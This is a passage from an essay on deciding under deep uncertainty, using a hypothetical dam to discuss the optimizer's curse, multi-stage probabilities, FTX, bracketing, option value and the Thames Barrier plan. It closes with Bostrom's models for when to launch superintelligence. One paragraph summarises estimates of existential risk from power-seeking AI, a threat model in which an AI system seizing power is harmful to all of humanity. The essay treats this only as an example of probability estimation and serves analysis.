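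Researchers also have no unbiased list of policies that governments defended with long projections from which to estimate the prior, so the figure of 1,000 units is invented. David Barry, a commenter on Karnofsky's post, showed how much such choices matter. He took an official estimate that a health programme could save a life for $100, assumed the programme was in the top 5 percent, and worked back to the cost of saving a life through a typical programme. That cost would be about $260 if nearly all programmes fell within a tenfold range, but about $4,500 if they covered a ten-thousandfold range.

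Correcting twice for the same problem is also a danger. If the engineers have already lowered their estimate because most dams fall short of expectations, the government shouldn't lower it again. Dario Amodei thought the formula he derived for Karnofsky was better for showing that raw estimates are misleading than for producing exact corrections. GiveWell explains in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it mostly deals with the optimizer's curse by adjusting important inputs sceptically, and admits that it hasn't always done so.

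Shrinkage applies equally to benefits and harms. An estimated distant harm of 5,000 units, with an error of 5,000, also shrinks to about 192, so opponents of the reservoir can't take their predictions of disaster at face value either. If the estimated loss of the town has an error of 100 units, the same formula reduces it only from 1,000 to 990. This difference comes from the quality of the evidence, and would be the same if the well-documented effect were a benefit and the speculative one a harm.

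### Plans that need many steps

Suppose the reservoir will succeed only if six things happen. The climate must become drier, builders must finish the dam, silt must not fill it, later governments must maintain it, people must still live in the region, and no cheaper source of water must appear. If each has a 55 percent chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 0.55^6, or about 2.8 percent, and the plan gains about 1,800 units if we ignore backfire. If each has a 45 percent chance, the chance of all six is about 0.8 percent, and the plan loses about 170 units. People could easily and honestly disagree by ten percentage points at each step, and that difference changes the final probability by a factor of more than three.

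A defender who tells the story as a whole may never do this multiplication. Details make a story easier to imagine and can make it seem more likely, even though each one is another thing that could go wrong. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. Another judged how likely it was that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would invade Poland. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although both events together can't be more likely than the break alone.

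Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can also make an estimate too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Silver gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, which implied at most 2 percent overall. By late March Trump had passed four of the stages. At 50 percent for each of the two remaining stages, his chance would have been 25 percent, but it was 75 percent on prediction markets.

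The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes his main complaint, that people forget to use conditional probabilities. When we estimate the probability of a later step, we should imagine a world in which every earlier step has succeeded, which is often more favourable than ours. A region that has finished the dam and kept silt out of it probably has competent engineers and a stable government. If the six probabilities rise from 45 to 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 percent as the steps succeed, their product is 3.4 percent, about four times the result of using 45 percent for every step.

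A list of steps can also leave out alternative ways to complete a step. Suppose a private company or a farmers' cooperative could maintain the dam if the government didn't, and each of the three has an independent 45 percent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 83 percent. With the other five steps at 45 percent, this raises the total from 0.8 to 1.5 percent, and the plan gains about 540 units instead of losing 170. However, the plan's defender can count only alternatives that use the reservoir, so the prospect of cheap desalination doesn't strengthen the case for the plan.

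Estimates of distant harms can also be too high. An opponent may tell a detailed story of disaster without multiplying the probabilities of its steps, or may list so many routes to disaster that at least one seems almost certain. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the second mistake. If someone lists twenty independent ways a dam could backfire and gives each a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening is about 18 percent. If the true chance of each is 0.1 percent, the combined chance is about 2 percent. People find it hard to judge such small probabilities, and slight overestimates can add up to a large one.

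People who multiply the probabilities of separate steps have reached very different estimates of the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. *Power seeking AI and existential risk* summarises a 2021 report in which the analyst Joe Carlsmith used this method to estimate a risk of about 5 percent by 2070. He later raised it to more than 10 percent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a critic gave three of the premises probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. Writing out the steps shows where the two disagree, but not who is right.

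### Justifications that benefit the person making them

Even an analyst with nothing to gain could make the errors described so far. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky (2008) discussed people who gain from what they propose. He argued that humans may have evolved to believe sincerely that they are acting for the group while behaving in ways that benefit themselves. A revolutionary can take power believing it is for the people's sake, then become as corrupt as the old rulers without having planned to. A summary of the essay compares this to running on "corrupted hardware". Yudkowsky concluded that, even if only consequences matter, people who seem to have found an exception to a rule against harmful means have good reason to follow the rule anyway.

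Approval from someone who stands to gain can be weak evidence that a proposal is justified. Suppose one in twenty proposals to sacrifice a town for a dam is justified, and a minister who would gain from the dams approves 90 percent of the justified proposals but also 60 percent of the others. The minister's approval then raises the probability that a proposal is justified from 5 percent to only about 7 percent. If a reviewer with nothing to gain also approved 90 percent of the justified proposals but only 5 percent of the others, the reviewer's approval would raise it to 49 percent. The calculation is the same even if the minister is completely sincere.

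Opponents of action can be biased too, so this doesn't support always distrusting the case for action. A minister who fears losing the next election may exaggerate the reasons for leaving the town alone, and a landowner in the valley may sincerely overestimate the danger of the dam. People who sell flood defences or raise money by warning of disaster have an interest in high estimates of distant harm. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against a costly means when its proponents would gain money, power or praise before anyone could tell whether it had worked.

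People have suspected such reasoning in the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried had said he was making money to give it away, and FTX funded work meant to improve the long-term future. In November 2022, FTX could not pay customers who tried to withdraw their deposits. A year later, a federal jury in New York convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024, finding that customers had lost $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion.

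The trial established that Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, took customers' deposits and used them for investments, loan repayments, property, political donations and charity. Later recoveries allowed the bankruptcy estate to promise most customers more than the dollar value of their accounts at the time of the collapse. Kaplan did not accept this as a defence, since winning a bet with stolen money does not undo the theft.

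The evidence about motive is weaker. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and thought that rules against lying and stealing did not fit into that view. She also said he would accept a coin toss in which losing destroyed the world, if winning would make the world more than twice as good. Ellison had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, so she had a reason to help their case, though that doesn't make her account false. Bankman-Fried told the jury that he had made mistakes but had not defrauded anyone.

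His other statements conflict. Days after the collapse, a Vox journalist asked him in a written exchange whether his talk of ethics had mostly been a front, and he agreed. He later said he had been referring to the things companies do to look good. At sentencing, Kaplan said Bankman-Fried had wanted great political influence and had made a bad bet about getting caught.

The court records show that he committed fraud, and one witness described how he talked about rules. The claim that he took the money because he expected it to do more good elsewhere is an inference. He may have wanted wealth and influence and used charity as a cover, or he may have had both motives and been unable to separate them. Yudkowsky's argument predicts this mixture of motives, but the evidence doesn't establish it.

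If he did make such a calculation, it left out a large harm to the charitable work he was funding. The staff of FTX's main charitable fund resigned, grantees lost money they had been promised, and the bankruptcy estate asked some charities to return donations. Outsiders could learn little from his stated aims, since a sincere altruist and a person using altruism as a cover would have said much the same things. We can't tell from one case how often good intentions lead to fraud, and many fraudsters have never claimed to be helping anyone.

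### When any one of several people can act

Unselfish people can also cause harm by overestimating the value of an action, if each is free to act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several agents who all want what is best for everyone, and any one of whom could start a project that affects them all. If each relies on their own judgement, the project will go ahead more often than it should, because one agent who overestimates its value is enough to start it.

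Suppose five provinces share a river, and any one of them could build the dam alone. The plan's true value to the region is −1,000 units, and each province makes an independent estimate with a standard deviation of 2,000. As before, each has a 31 percent chance of thinking the dam worthwhile. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69^5, or about 84 percent, and with ten provinces it is about 98 percent. If the five had to decide by majority vote, the chance of approving the dam would be about 17 percent.

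This resembles the winner's curse at auctions, which opens *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016). The winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else judged the item to be worth less. Likewise, a province that is alone in wanting the dam should ask why the others declined. If its estimate is +1,000 and the other four average −1,500, the average of all five is −1,000. The province would learn less from the others' decisions if they couldn't afford to build or had never considered it. If all five relied on the same climate model and made the same errors, there would be no curse, and the chance of a dam would stay at 31 percent.

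Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. But the principle can block a good plan. If the dam is really worth +1,000 units, at least one of the five provinces will almost certainly build it if each can act alone, while a majority vote would reject it about 17 percent of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people acting without general consent have often done good, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle.

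Overestimated harms have the same effect when any one party can stop a plan. If all five provinces must agree, the dam worth +1,000 units goes ahead only about 16 percent of the time, because any province that overestimates the danger can block it. Whether a group acts too often or too rarely therefore depends partly on whether one member can start a project alone or veto it alone.

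## Whether uncertainty is a reason to hold back

When nobody knows whether a dam will do good, refusing to build it isn't always the safe choice, because leaving the town where it is will also shape the next century. The region may run short of water, farmers may leave, and different children will be born than if the families had moved. If we know too little to predict what the dam will do, we know just as little about what will happen without it, so this uncertainty is not a good reason to give each province a veto.

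The reservoir's range of −6,000 to +4,000 units makes it easy to miss that the uncertainty applies equally to leaving the town alone, because we set the value of that option at zero as a reference point. If we set the value of building the dam at zero instead, leaving the town alone would be worth between −4,000 and +6,000 units. A campaigner who says "we can't foresee the results, so we mustn't build" could just as well use the same reasoning to conclude that we must build.

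The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a similar objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005) to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which forbid an act until someone has shown that it is safe. He argued that such a rule forbids every option. If a regulator approves new drugs slowly, some patients die waiting for them, and if it approves them quickly, others die of side effects.

An argument for holding back must therefore rest on a difference between the two choices. The most obvious difference is that only one of them is certain to make people lose their homes.

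### Deciding by the effects we can judge

Kollin and colleagues build a theory of choice, called bracketing, on this difference. We set aside the people for whom we are clueless about which option is better, and decide by what happens to the rest. Clearing the valley is worse for the townspeople by 1,000 units on every probability assignment in the credal set. For the people of the next century, the effect could be anything from −5,000 to +5,000. Under bracketing, we set them aside and count only the townspeople's loss, so the government should leave the town alone, whereas maximality permitted both choices.

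Bracketing is a view about what we ought to choose when we can't know whether the dam would do more harm than good overall, and it leaves that question open. Its main support is that it matches common sense in cases like the choice between the two charities. The philosopher Brian Hedden objects that if the considerations about future people don't balance exactly, there is no tie for the townspeople's loss to break. Kollin and colleagues reply that this begs the question, because on their view, effects we are clueless about give us no reason either way. Each side relies on its own account of how reasons combine, so the case for bracketing depends largely on whether it gives believable verdicts in other cases.

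Bracketing comes in two versions. In bottom-up bracketing, we consider each person separately, drop everyone for whom the comparison is unclear, and add up the effects on those who remain. In top-down bracketing, we look for the largest groups whose combined gain or loss is clear, even if the effect on some members is not.

Suppose a different dam leaves the town 1,000 units worse off and diverts a river between two cities. Depending on how the climate changes, either the northern city gains 20,000 units and the southern one loses 10,000, or the other way round, and nobody can say which is more likely. The total is +9,000 either way, but the effect on each city is unclear. Bottom-up bracketing therefore leaves out both cities, counts only the town's loss, and rejects the dam, even though it is certain to do good overall. Top-down bracketing accepts the dam because the total effect on everyone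 is clear. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because of cases like this.

The top-down version also has an odd result. Suppose the dam floods a small town in each city's province, with a loss of 1,000 units in each town. The effect on the northern city is unclear, so the northern province should oppose the dam because of the town's loss. The same is true in the south. For the whole country, however, the dam is certain to bring 8,000 units, so the country should build it even though both provinces should oppose it. Kollin and colleagues accept this, since the two cities' uncertain prospects add up to a certain gain only when we consider them together.

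The bottom-up version still has defenders. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) presents it as a person-centred response to cluelessness. Someone who thinks we must justify an act to each person it affects might accept losing a guaranteed overall gain. That seems a lot for a government to give up when choosing between public works.

Both versions also need to settle who or what the "people" are. Clearing the town changes who is born, so some happy people will exist only if the dam goes ahead and others only if it doesn't. If never existing counts as a value of zero, we can pick out one group for whom building is clearly better and another for whom it is clearly worse. These groups conflict, so top-down bracketing may give no verdict. Kollin and colleagues suggest counting regions of space and time instead, such as the valley in the 2090s. We may then be clueless about how well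 things will go there under either plan, and can set the region aside. But a region can't be wronged, so it is a strange basis for a moral theory.

### Rankings that go in circles

Another objection to bracketing is that it can produce cyclic preferences. In this example, adapted from Kollin and colleagues, a government chooses among three water plans, and the evidence is consistent with any probability that the climate will become drier.

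| Value to each group | People today | Future people if it gets drier | Future people if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Plan B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Plan C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

It is unclear whether A or B is better for future people, so bracketing compares them only by their effects on people today and ranks A above B. It ranks B above C for the same reason. But C is better than A for future people by at least 8 units in either climate, which outweighs the 2 units that people today would lose. So bracketing ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A.

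If the government must choose one of the three plans, each loses to another. Kollin and colleagues suggest a rule that rejects an option only if some rival beats both that option and everything that option beats. This rule permits all three plans, so the government may choose any of them but has no guidance about which.

Cycles may also lead people to accept a worse outcome and get nothing in return. Suppose the government holds plan A and can swap it for A-minus, which is slightly worse for everyone. If it declines, it can swap A for B, and if it declines again, it can swap A for C. It can foresee that it would take C at the last step, and would therefore take B at the step before to avoid C. So its choice at the start is between A-minus and B. A-minus is better than B under bracketing, so the government ends up with a worse version of the plan it already had.

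Kollin and colleagues avoid this result by applying bracketing later. The government should first discard any sequence of choices that an ordinary comparison across the whole credal set rules out. This excludes ending with A-minus or keeping A to the end, because C has a higher total value than either at every probability. That leaves sequences ending in B or C, and bracketing picks B. But the government then takes B even though bracketing would rank A-minus above B in a direct comparison.

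They admit that this solution may not be the best one, partly because it may fail to recommend gathering information that would end our cluelessness about some group. This is a serious gap for decisions about the next century, since learning more is often the most useful thing a government can do.

### Distant risks that threaten the living

Kollin and colleagues think that bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the far future. But a pandemic, a nuclear war or an accident with advanced AI could kill people who are alive now, and under bracketing their deaths still count, even though the same catastrophe would also affect the next million years.

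Bracketing supports work against a catastrophe only if we can tell whether a particular measure would make living people safer. Borrowing examples from Friederich, Kollin and colleagues point out that cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and that research on new pathogens might help someone make a weapon. If we can't weigh such dangers against the benefits, we are clueless about the effect on the living too. Stockpiling masks is much less likely to backfire in these ways. The case for each measure therefore depends on the evidence about it, not on a label such as "long-term".

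For the same reason, bracketing could support the reservoir. Suppose the drought might come within thirty years, and the evidence shows that the townspeople's children would gain at least 1,500 units in expectation from the water. The town and its children together would then gain at least 500 units. If we remained clueless about the effects on everyone born later, then under bracketing the government should build it.

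Bracketing can also fail to protect people from harm. Suppose people today could gain 1,000 units by draining an aquifer, and nobody could tell whether people in the next century would be better or worse off as a result. Under bracketing, they should drain it. In practice, we usually have evidence that using up a region's water will hurt later generations, so their interests would count. But the example shows that bracketing favours people whose interests are easiest to predict, usually those alive now.

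### Who has to prove the case

People who oppose a harmful means often say that whoever wants to use it has the burden of proof. On this view, if the government can't show that a reservoir is worth the loss of a town, the town stays, even if opponents haven't shown that building it would do more harm than good.

This is hard to defend as a claim about evidence alone, so the unequal burden needs another justification. The probability that the dam will succeed is the same whoever proposes it, and an opponent who confidently predicts that it will ruin the region needs good evidence too.

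In a criminal trial, a juror who thinks the defendant is probably guilty must still acquit if there is reasonable doubt. This rule reflects a moral judgement that punishing an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one, not a belief that defendants are usually innocent. It settles what the court should do when the evidence is inconclusive. Similarly, the burden of proof on the government could reflect a judgement that forcing people out of their homes for nothing is worse than missing a chance to provide water. Someone who thinks that harming people and failing to help them are equally bad can reject that burden without misreading any evidence.

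Part of the rule has a basis in evidence. People who propose a project tend to overestimate its benefits, and they usually control the surveys and engineering studies. Making them publish and defend the evidence is a good way to correct for this. But opponents can underestimate the benefits, so this is a reason to scrutinize both sides carefully rather than to give one a permanent advantage.

Placing the burden of proof on anyone who wants change would also protect bad arrangements. If a factory is already poisoning a river, its owners could demand that the villagers downstream prove that closing it is worth the lost jobs. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for bias toward the status quo in 2006. When people oppose a change in one direction, we ask whether they would welcome a change in the opposite direction. If they oppose both, they should give a reason to think that the present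 arrangement is the best one.

Suppose the dam had stood for a century and somebody proposed to drain the lake, which would deprive the lakeside villagers of their livelihoods. Someone who would have opposed building the dam might also oppose draining the lake. Both changes would force a serious loss on people who have built their lives around the valley as it is, and that is a better explanation than bias towards whatever already exists. Placing the burden of justification on whoever would cause the harm protects the townspeople from the dam and the villagers from the draining of the lake. It also places the burden on the factory's owners, because they are doing the poisoning, even though they want nothing to change.

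This version is fairer, but it can still leave people in a bad situation that nobody is causing. If malaria is killing people in the valley, for example, no one has to justify letting it continue. The burden of justifying an act should therefore depend on the act's net harm, and become lighter as doing nothing becomes worse. Better forecasts can't settle how heavy the burden should be when the net harm is large, because that is a moral question.

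### Waiting in order to learn

Sometimes there is a reason to delay that doesn't depend on a special moral rule. A government that floods a valley to build a dam can't bring back the town that was there, but if it waits, it can still build the dam later, after it has learned more.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a planner who replaces each uncertain result with its average, and then asks whether to build now or never, will make irreversible choices too often. The planner leaves out the value of being able to decide later with better information. Economists call this option value, and it exists even for someone who does not dislike risk.

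Suppose the gap between the dam's chances of succeeding and backfiring, p − q, is equally likely to be +5 or −5 percentage points, and that a few years of research will reveal which. The average gap is zero, so building now is worth −1,000 units. If the government waits, half the time it will learn that the gap is +5 points and build, for a gain of 5,000 − 1,000 = 4,000 units. Otherwise it will leave the town alone and lose nothing, so waiting is worth 2,000 units on average.

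Delay usually reduces the benefit of acting. If it halves the dam's possible benefit, building after good news yields 2,500 − 1,000 = 1,500 units, and waiting is worth 750. If it destroys 80 percent of the benefit, the benefit after good news is only 1,000 units, which just offsets the loss of the town, so waiting is worth nothing.

Waiting can be better than building now even if the dam already looks worthwhile. In the earlier example, a year of study would either raise the gap to 3.5 points or lower it to −0.5. Building now was worth 500 units and waiting was worth 1,250, so the government should build at once only if delay would destroy more than about 43 percent of the benefit.

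These sums assume that good and bad news are equally likely, but a planner facing deep uncertainty may have no grounds for that assumption. In the example with gaps of +5 and −5 points, the odds don't affect the choice as long as nothing is lost by waiting. Let g be the probability of good news. Building now is worth 10,000g − 6,000 units and waiting is worth 4,000g, so waiting is better for every g below 1. Waiting is also better than giving up the dam for good, unless g is zero. The government therefore doesn't need to know the odds to know that it should wait, and even someone who rejects bracketing and the burden of proof should agree. If delay halves the benefit, though, waiting is worth only 1,500g, and building now is better once g is above about 71 percent. If the evidence allows values of g on both sides of that figure, the two choices are incomparable again.

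The case for waiting depends on learning something relevant before it is too late. Research can improve estimates of how fast silt will fill the reservoir, but may never reveal whether a government eighty years from now will pay for repairs. If nothing relevant will become clearer, waiting only postpones the same choice. Sometimes people can learn only by acting. Suppose that building the dam would show within a few years whether the gap was +5 or −5, and that engineers could then remove the dam in time to prevent a backfire. Building would be worth 2,500 − 1,000 = 1,500 units, because the town would be lost either way. Waiting would still be better, at 2,000, if research could reveal the same thing, but if only the dam could reveal it, building would be the best choice.

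Doing nothing can also have irreversible effects. Economists faced this problem when working out how fast to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Money spent on a wind farm is hard to recover if warming turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait. But much of the carbon dioxide that people emit in the meantime stays in the air for centuries, which is a reason to act early. The argument from option value supports whichever choice keeps more useful options open, and this isn't always the one that changes least.

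A government can abuse the argument for waiting by promising another study every time the last one ends. Waiting to learn is no different from putting off a decision unless someone has said what they hope to find out, by when, and what they will do in response.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Planners have tried to meet these conditions with methods such as robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and his colleagues developed at the research institute RAND. Analysts using it start with a plan and look for the futures in which it would fail, whereas they would normally agree on a forecast first and then look for the best plan.

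The analysts list the available measures, the things nobody can predict, and the results people care about. They run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with a different combination of assumptions. They then look for what the runs with bad results have in common, change the plan to deal with it, and test it again. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert and two colleagues tried this on a simple model of growth and pollution. Policies that never changed did badly in some futures, while those that set a near-term target and relaxed it if costs rose too high did reasonably well in most.

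For the reservoir, such a search might show that nearly all the worst results involve a city growing in the valley below the dam. The government could then ban construction there. If the ban reduced the highest credible chance of backfire from 5 percent to 1 percent and changed nothing else, the plan's lowest value would rise from −6,000 to −2,000 units, and its highest would stay at +4,000. The evidence still wouldn't show that the dam is worthwhile, but the government would have removed most of the danger without having to agree on any probability.

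For this method, Lempert and his colleagues recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing a plan that does well enough across a wide range of futures instead of the one with the highest expected value. In *Tough Enough?* (2022), Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad ask whether this rule is plausible only because people quietly assume that a plan that works in most of the listed futures will probably work. That assumption would bring back the probabilities the analysts said they didn't have. Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should settle for "well enough" instead of looking for the most robust plan available.

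The way analysts list possible futures can change the dam's success rate. Suppose they consider two climates, drier and unchanged, and two kinds of later government, one that maintains the dam and one that neglects it. The dam does well only if the climate is drier and the government maintains it, which is one future in four. If another team divides "drier" into slightly, moderately and severely drier, there are eight futures, and the dam does well in three of them. Its success rate rises from 25 to 37.5 percent with no new evidence, just as the chance of a red book on the bookshelf depended on how many other colours someone listed.

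Defenders can answer that the method is meant to find weaknesses, and that analysts needn't count successes. A dam that fails whenever a later government neglects it has that weakness however many climates the analysts model. This is a good answer, but analysts still can't use the method to find weaknesses that the model leaves out, or to judge whether a known weakness is likely enough for a government to worry about. Someone also has to decide what "well enough" means. If it means that the region never runs short of water, leaving the town alone will fail in many futures, but if it means that nobody loses their home, building will fail in all of them.

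### The Thames Estuary plan

London's flood defences are one of the best-known tests of a plan that changes as people learn. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river, closes when a high tide threatens to flood the city. The barrier and some 330 kilometres of walls, embankments and smaller gates protect 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). In 2012 the agency and its partners adopted a plan for the rest of the century that used adaptive pathways. It set out several possible sequences of works, rather than a single programme, and a procedure for switching between them.

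The plan fixed how high to raise the walls at each stage but allowed the dates to change. The original deadlines were 2040 for walls downstream of the barrier, 2065 for those upstream and 2070 for upgrading or replacing the barrier. Every five years, the agency checks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls and the number of people at risk. Every ten years, it revises the whole plan. The agency can bring the deadlines forward if the sea rises faster than expected, or spend the money later if it rises more slowly.

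One of the indicators is how often the barrier closes, which the agency wants to limit to an average of 50 times a year. Each closure wears the machinery and makes ships wait, and frequent closures leave engineers too little time for maintenance. The barrier closed 50 times in the stormy winter of 2013–14, and Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier's extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long term flood plans* reported that London's mayor had called for a review. Because the limit is an average, one bad winter didn't force an early replacement. This avoids an expensive overreaction to bad luck, but a real change will take several years to show.

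The early reviews show how hard such signs are to read. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the summary of the five-year review, found that the sea had risen by about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan had projected. A statistical analysis of past measurements suggested that a much faster rise was unlikely, though the reviewers warned that the analysis did not predict the effects of future climate change. By 2021 the Environment Agency was reporting that the rise had sped up over several decades, averaging 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990, compared with 1.4 since 1911. It decided to use the highest of the new national projections in its revision of the plan.

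The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that the 2023 revision of the plan moved the deadline for the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing what to do about the barrier from 2050 to 2040. In 2012 the best options had seemed to be upgrading the present barrier or building a new one further downstream at Long Reach. By 2023 the costs and benefits of all the options were much closer together, so the agency kept all of them open and promised to reassess them by 2030. It could not have done this if it had committed to one of the two favourites in 2012.

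The latest evidence is less reassuring. In August 2026 the Environment Agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to the web page for its plan, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). That month, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because its gates were closing more often than expected. Closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. A replacement would cost at least £20 billion. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, compares this with earlier public estimates of £6 billion to £9 billion.

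A trigger is useful only if people can detect the change and finish the work before the danger arrives. A new barrier for London could take up to 30 years to build. If London needs it by 2070, a decision in 2040 is just early enough. If London needs it by 2060, the government must decide by 2030, and if by 2050, it should have decided in 2020. The present barrier suggests that such a long delay is realistic, since it went into service in 1982, almost three decades after the 1953 flood that led to it. On these figures, London may already be running out of time to wait, even though the plan's reviews have worked much as its designers intended.

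An adaptive plan can set a date for action but can't ensure that the action happens. This one depends partly on people whom the agency doesn't control. The agency is responsible for only 12 percent of the estuary's more than 3,000 defences, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). Higher walls upstream would let the barrier close less often, but Rosanes reports doubts within the agency about whether it can get enough landowners to take part.

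The reservoir's planners could still take a similar approach by reserving the valley for a possible dam, measuring rainfall and silt for fifty years, and clearing the town only if the climate became dry enough. But unlike London's walls, the dam can't be raised in stages, and the people in its way would spend those decades not knowing whether they would have to leave. House prices would fall, businesses would invest elsewhere, and the council might see little point in repairing the school. If this did the townspeople 40 units of harm a year, the harm over fifty years would be 2,000 units, equal to the whole benefit of waiting.

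## Accepting a risk of catastrophe for the benefits of superintelligence

Waiting does far more harm when people are dying of something that a plan might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses this point to make a case for superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people at almost every intellectual task. He accepts that it might kill everyone, but compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, rather than to someone playing Russian roulette. The patient may die in surgery, but will die of the disease without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He also thinks that doing without it would leave us exposed to wars, engineered diseases and other dangers that it could help to prevent.

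Launching superintelligence would be a costly means because it would risk everyone's life in the hope of a cure for ageing. Unlike the reservoir's water, the cure might arrive in time for the people who bear the risk. It is still a distant end, because nobody has built a superintelligence or reversed ageing in a person, and we have as little basis for a forecast as Keynes had for predicting a European war in 1937. The first premise, that the harm is well evidenced, holds only in part. Everyone's death would be a catastrophe, but its probability is about as uncertain as the cure's. The best-documented number in the debate is the 170,000 deaths a day, which is a reason to launch sooner.

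### The choice between now and never

In his simplest model, Bostrom compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now alive have an average of about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07 percent a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If the probability that the launch kills everyone at once is x, launching gives an average of 1,400 × (1 − x) years, which is more than 40 if x is below about 97 percent.

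The result doesn't depend much on the figure of 1,400, which Bostrom says he picked "somewhat arbitrarily" in a discussion below the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. A life expectancy of 200 years would still give a threshold of 80 percent, but the threshold would fall to 33 percent if the launch added only 20 years.

But few people face the model's choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, seem to favour building it after a very long delay. Even if launching today is better than never launching, it could still be worse than launching in ten years, which may be much safer.

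### How long to wait

Bostrom's later models address this. Suppose that safety research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying at a rate of 1 in 40 a year. Waiting makes sense until another year's reduction in risk is worth no more than the lives lost in that year. Rearranging the formula in his appendix shows that this happens when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

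(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), m₁ is the rate after it (0.0007), and r is the rate at which the risk falls (0.105 when compounded continuously). The answer is about 19 percent. If the risk starts below that, the model recommends launching immediately. It recommends waiting eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50 percent. In both of those cases, people would launch with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

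The best time to launch depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, launching at once is best in the basic model. If people discount later years of life by 3 percent a year, the best wait is 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching at once is best again. If each extra year is then worth somewhat less than the one before, the best wait is 4.4 years, and the risk at launch is 48 percent.

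In his most detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once a system is ready, because researchers can study the system and use it to help them. In one model, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent for the next year, and 5 percent for some years after that. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 26 percent. Bostrom sums up such results as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely. He gives plausible reasons for expecting a burst of progress, but the rates are assumptions, since nobody has had a superintelligence to study.

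The model also makes waiting look worse than it is by assuming that everyone has the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. That rate would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but about 170,000 people die each day, which comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of the population. Most people have a low chance of dying now and a high one in old age. With a death rate of 0.8 percent, the formula puts the best time to launch at a risk of about 6 percent instead of 19. For an initial risk of 20 percent, the wait grows from eight months to nearly eleven years. The true wait would be slightly shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

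Many people would still die during a longer wait, about 620 million in ten years at the present rate. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and that giving priority to the worst off would therefore shorten the wait. A healthy 20-year-old, who already has the low death rate that the launch is supposed to bring, loses almost nothing by waiting another year.

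### Whether a safe launch brings long lives

In these models, a launch that doesn't kill everyone always succeeds. But people could survive it and still age and die as before. Let s be the probability that a safe launch brings the long lives, and suppose that otherwise people keep their 40 years. Launching now then beats never launching if the risk of universal death is below

1 − 40 / (40 + 1,360s).

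Bostrom did not make this calculation, but it needs only one change to his model. The last two columns of the table show the results of the same change to his timing model, with the death rate he uses, an initial risk of 20 percent, and safety research that removes 10 percent of the risk each year.

| Chance that a safe launch brings long lives | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best wait | Risk at launch |
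|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97% | 8 months | 19% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 3 years | 15% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 13 years | 5% |
| 0.001 | 3% | 33 years | 0.6% |

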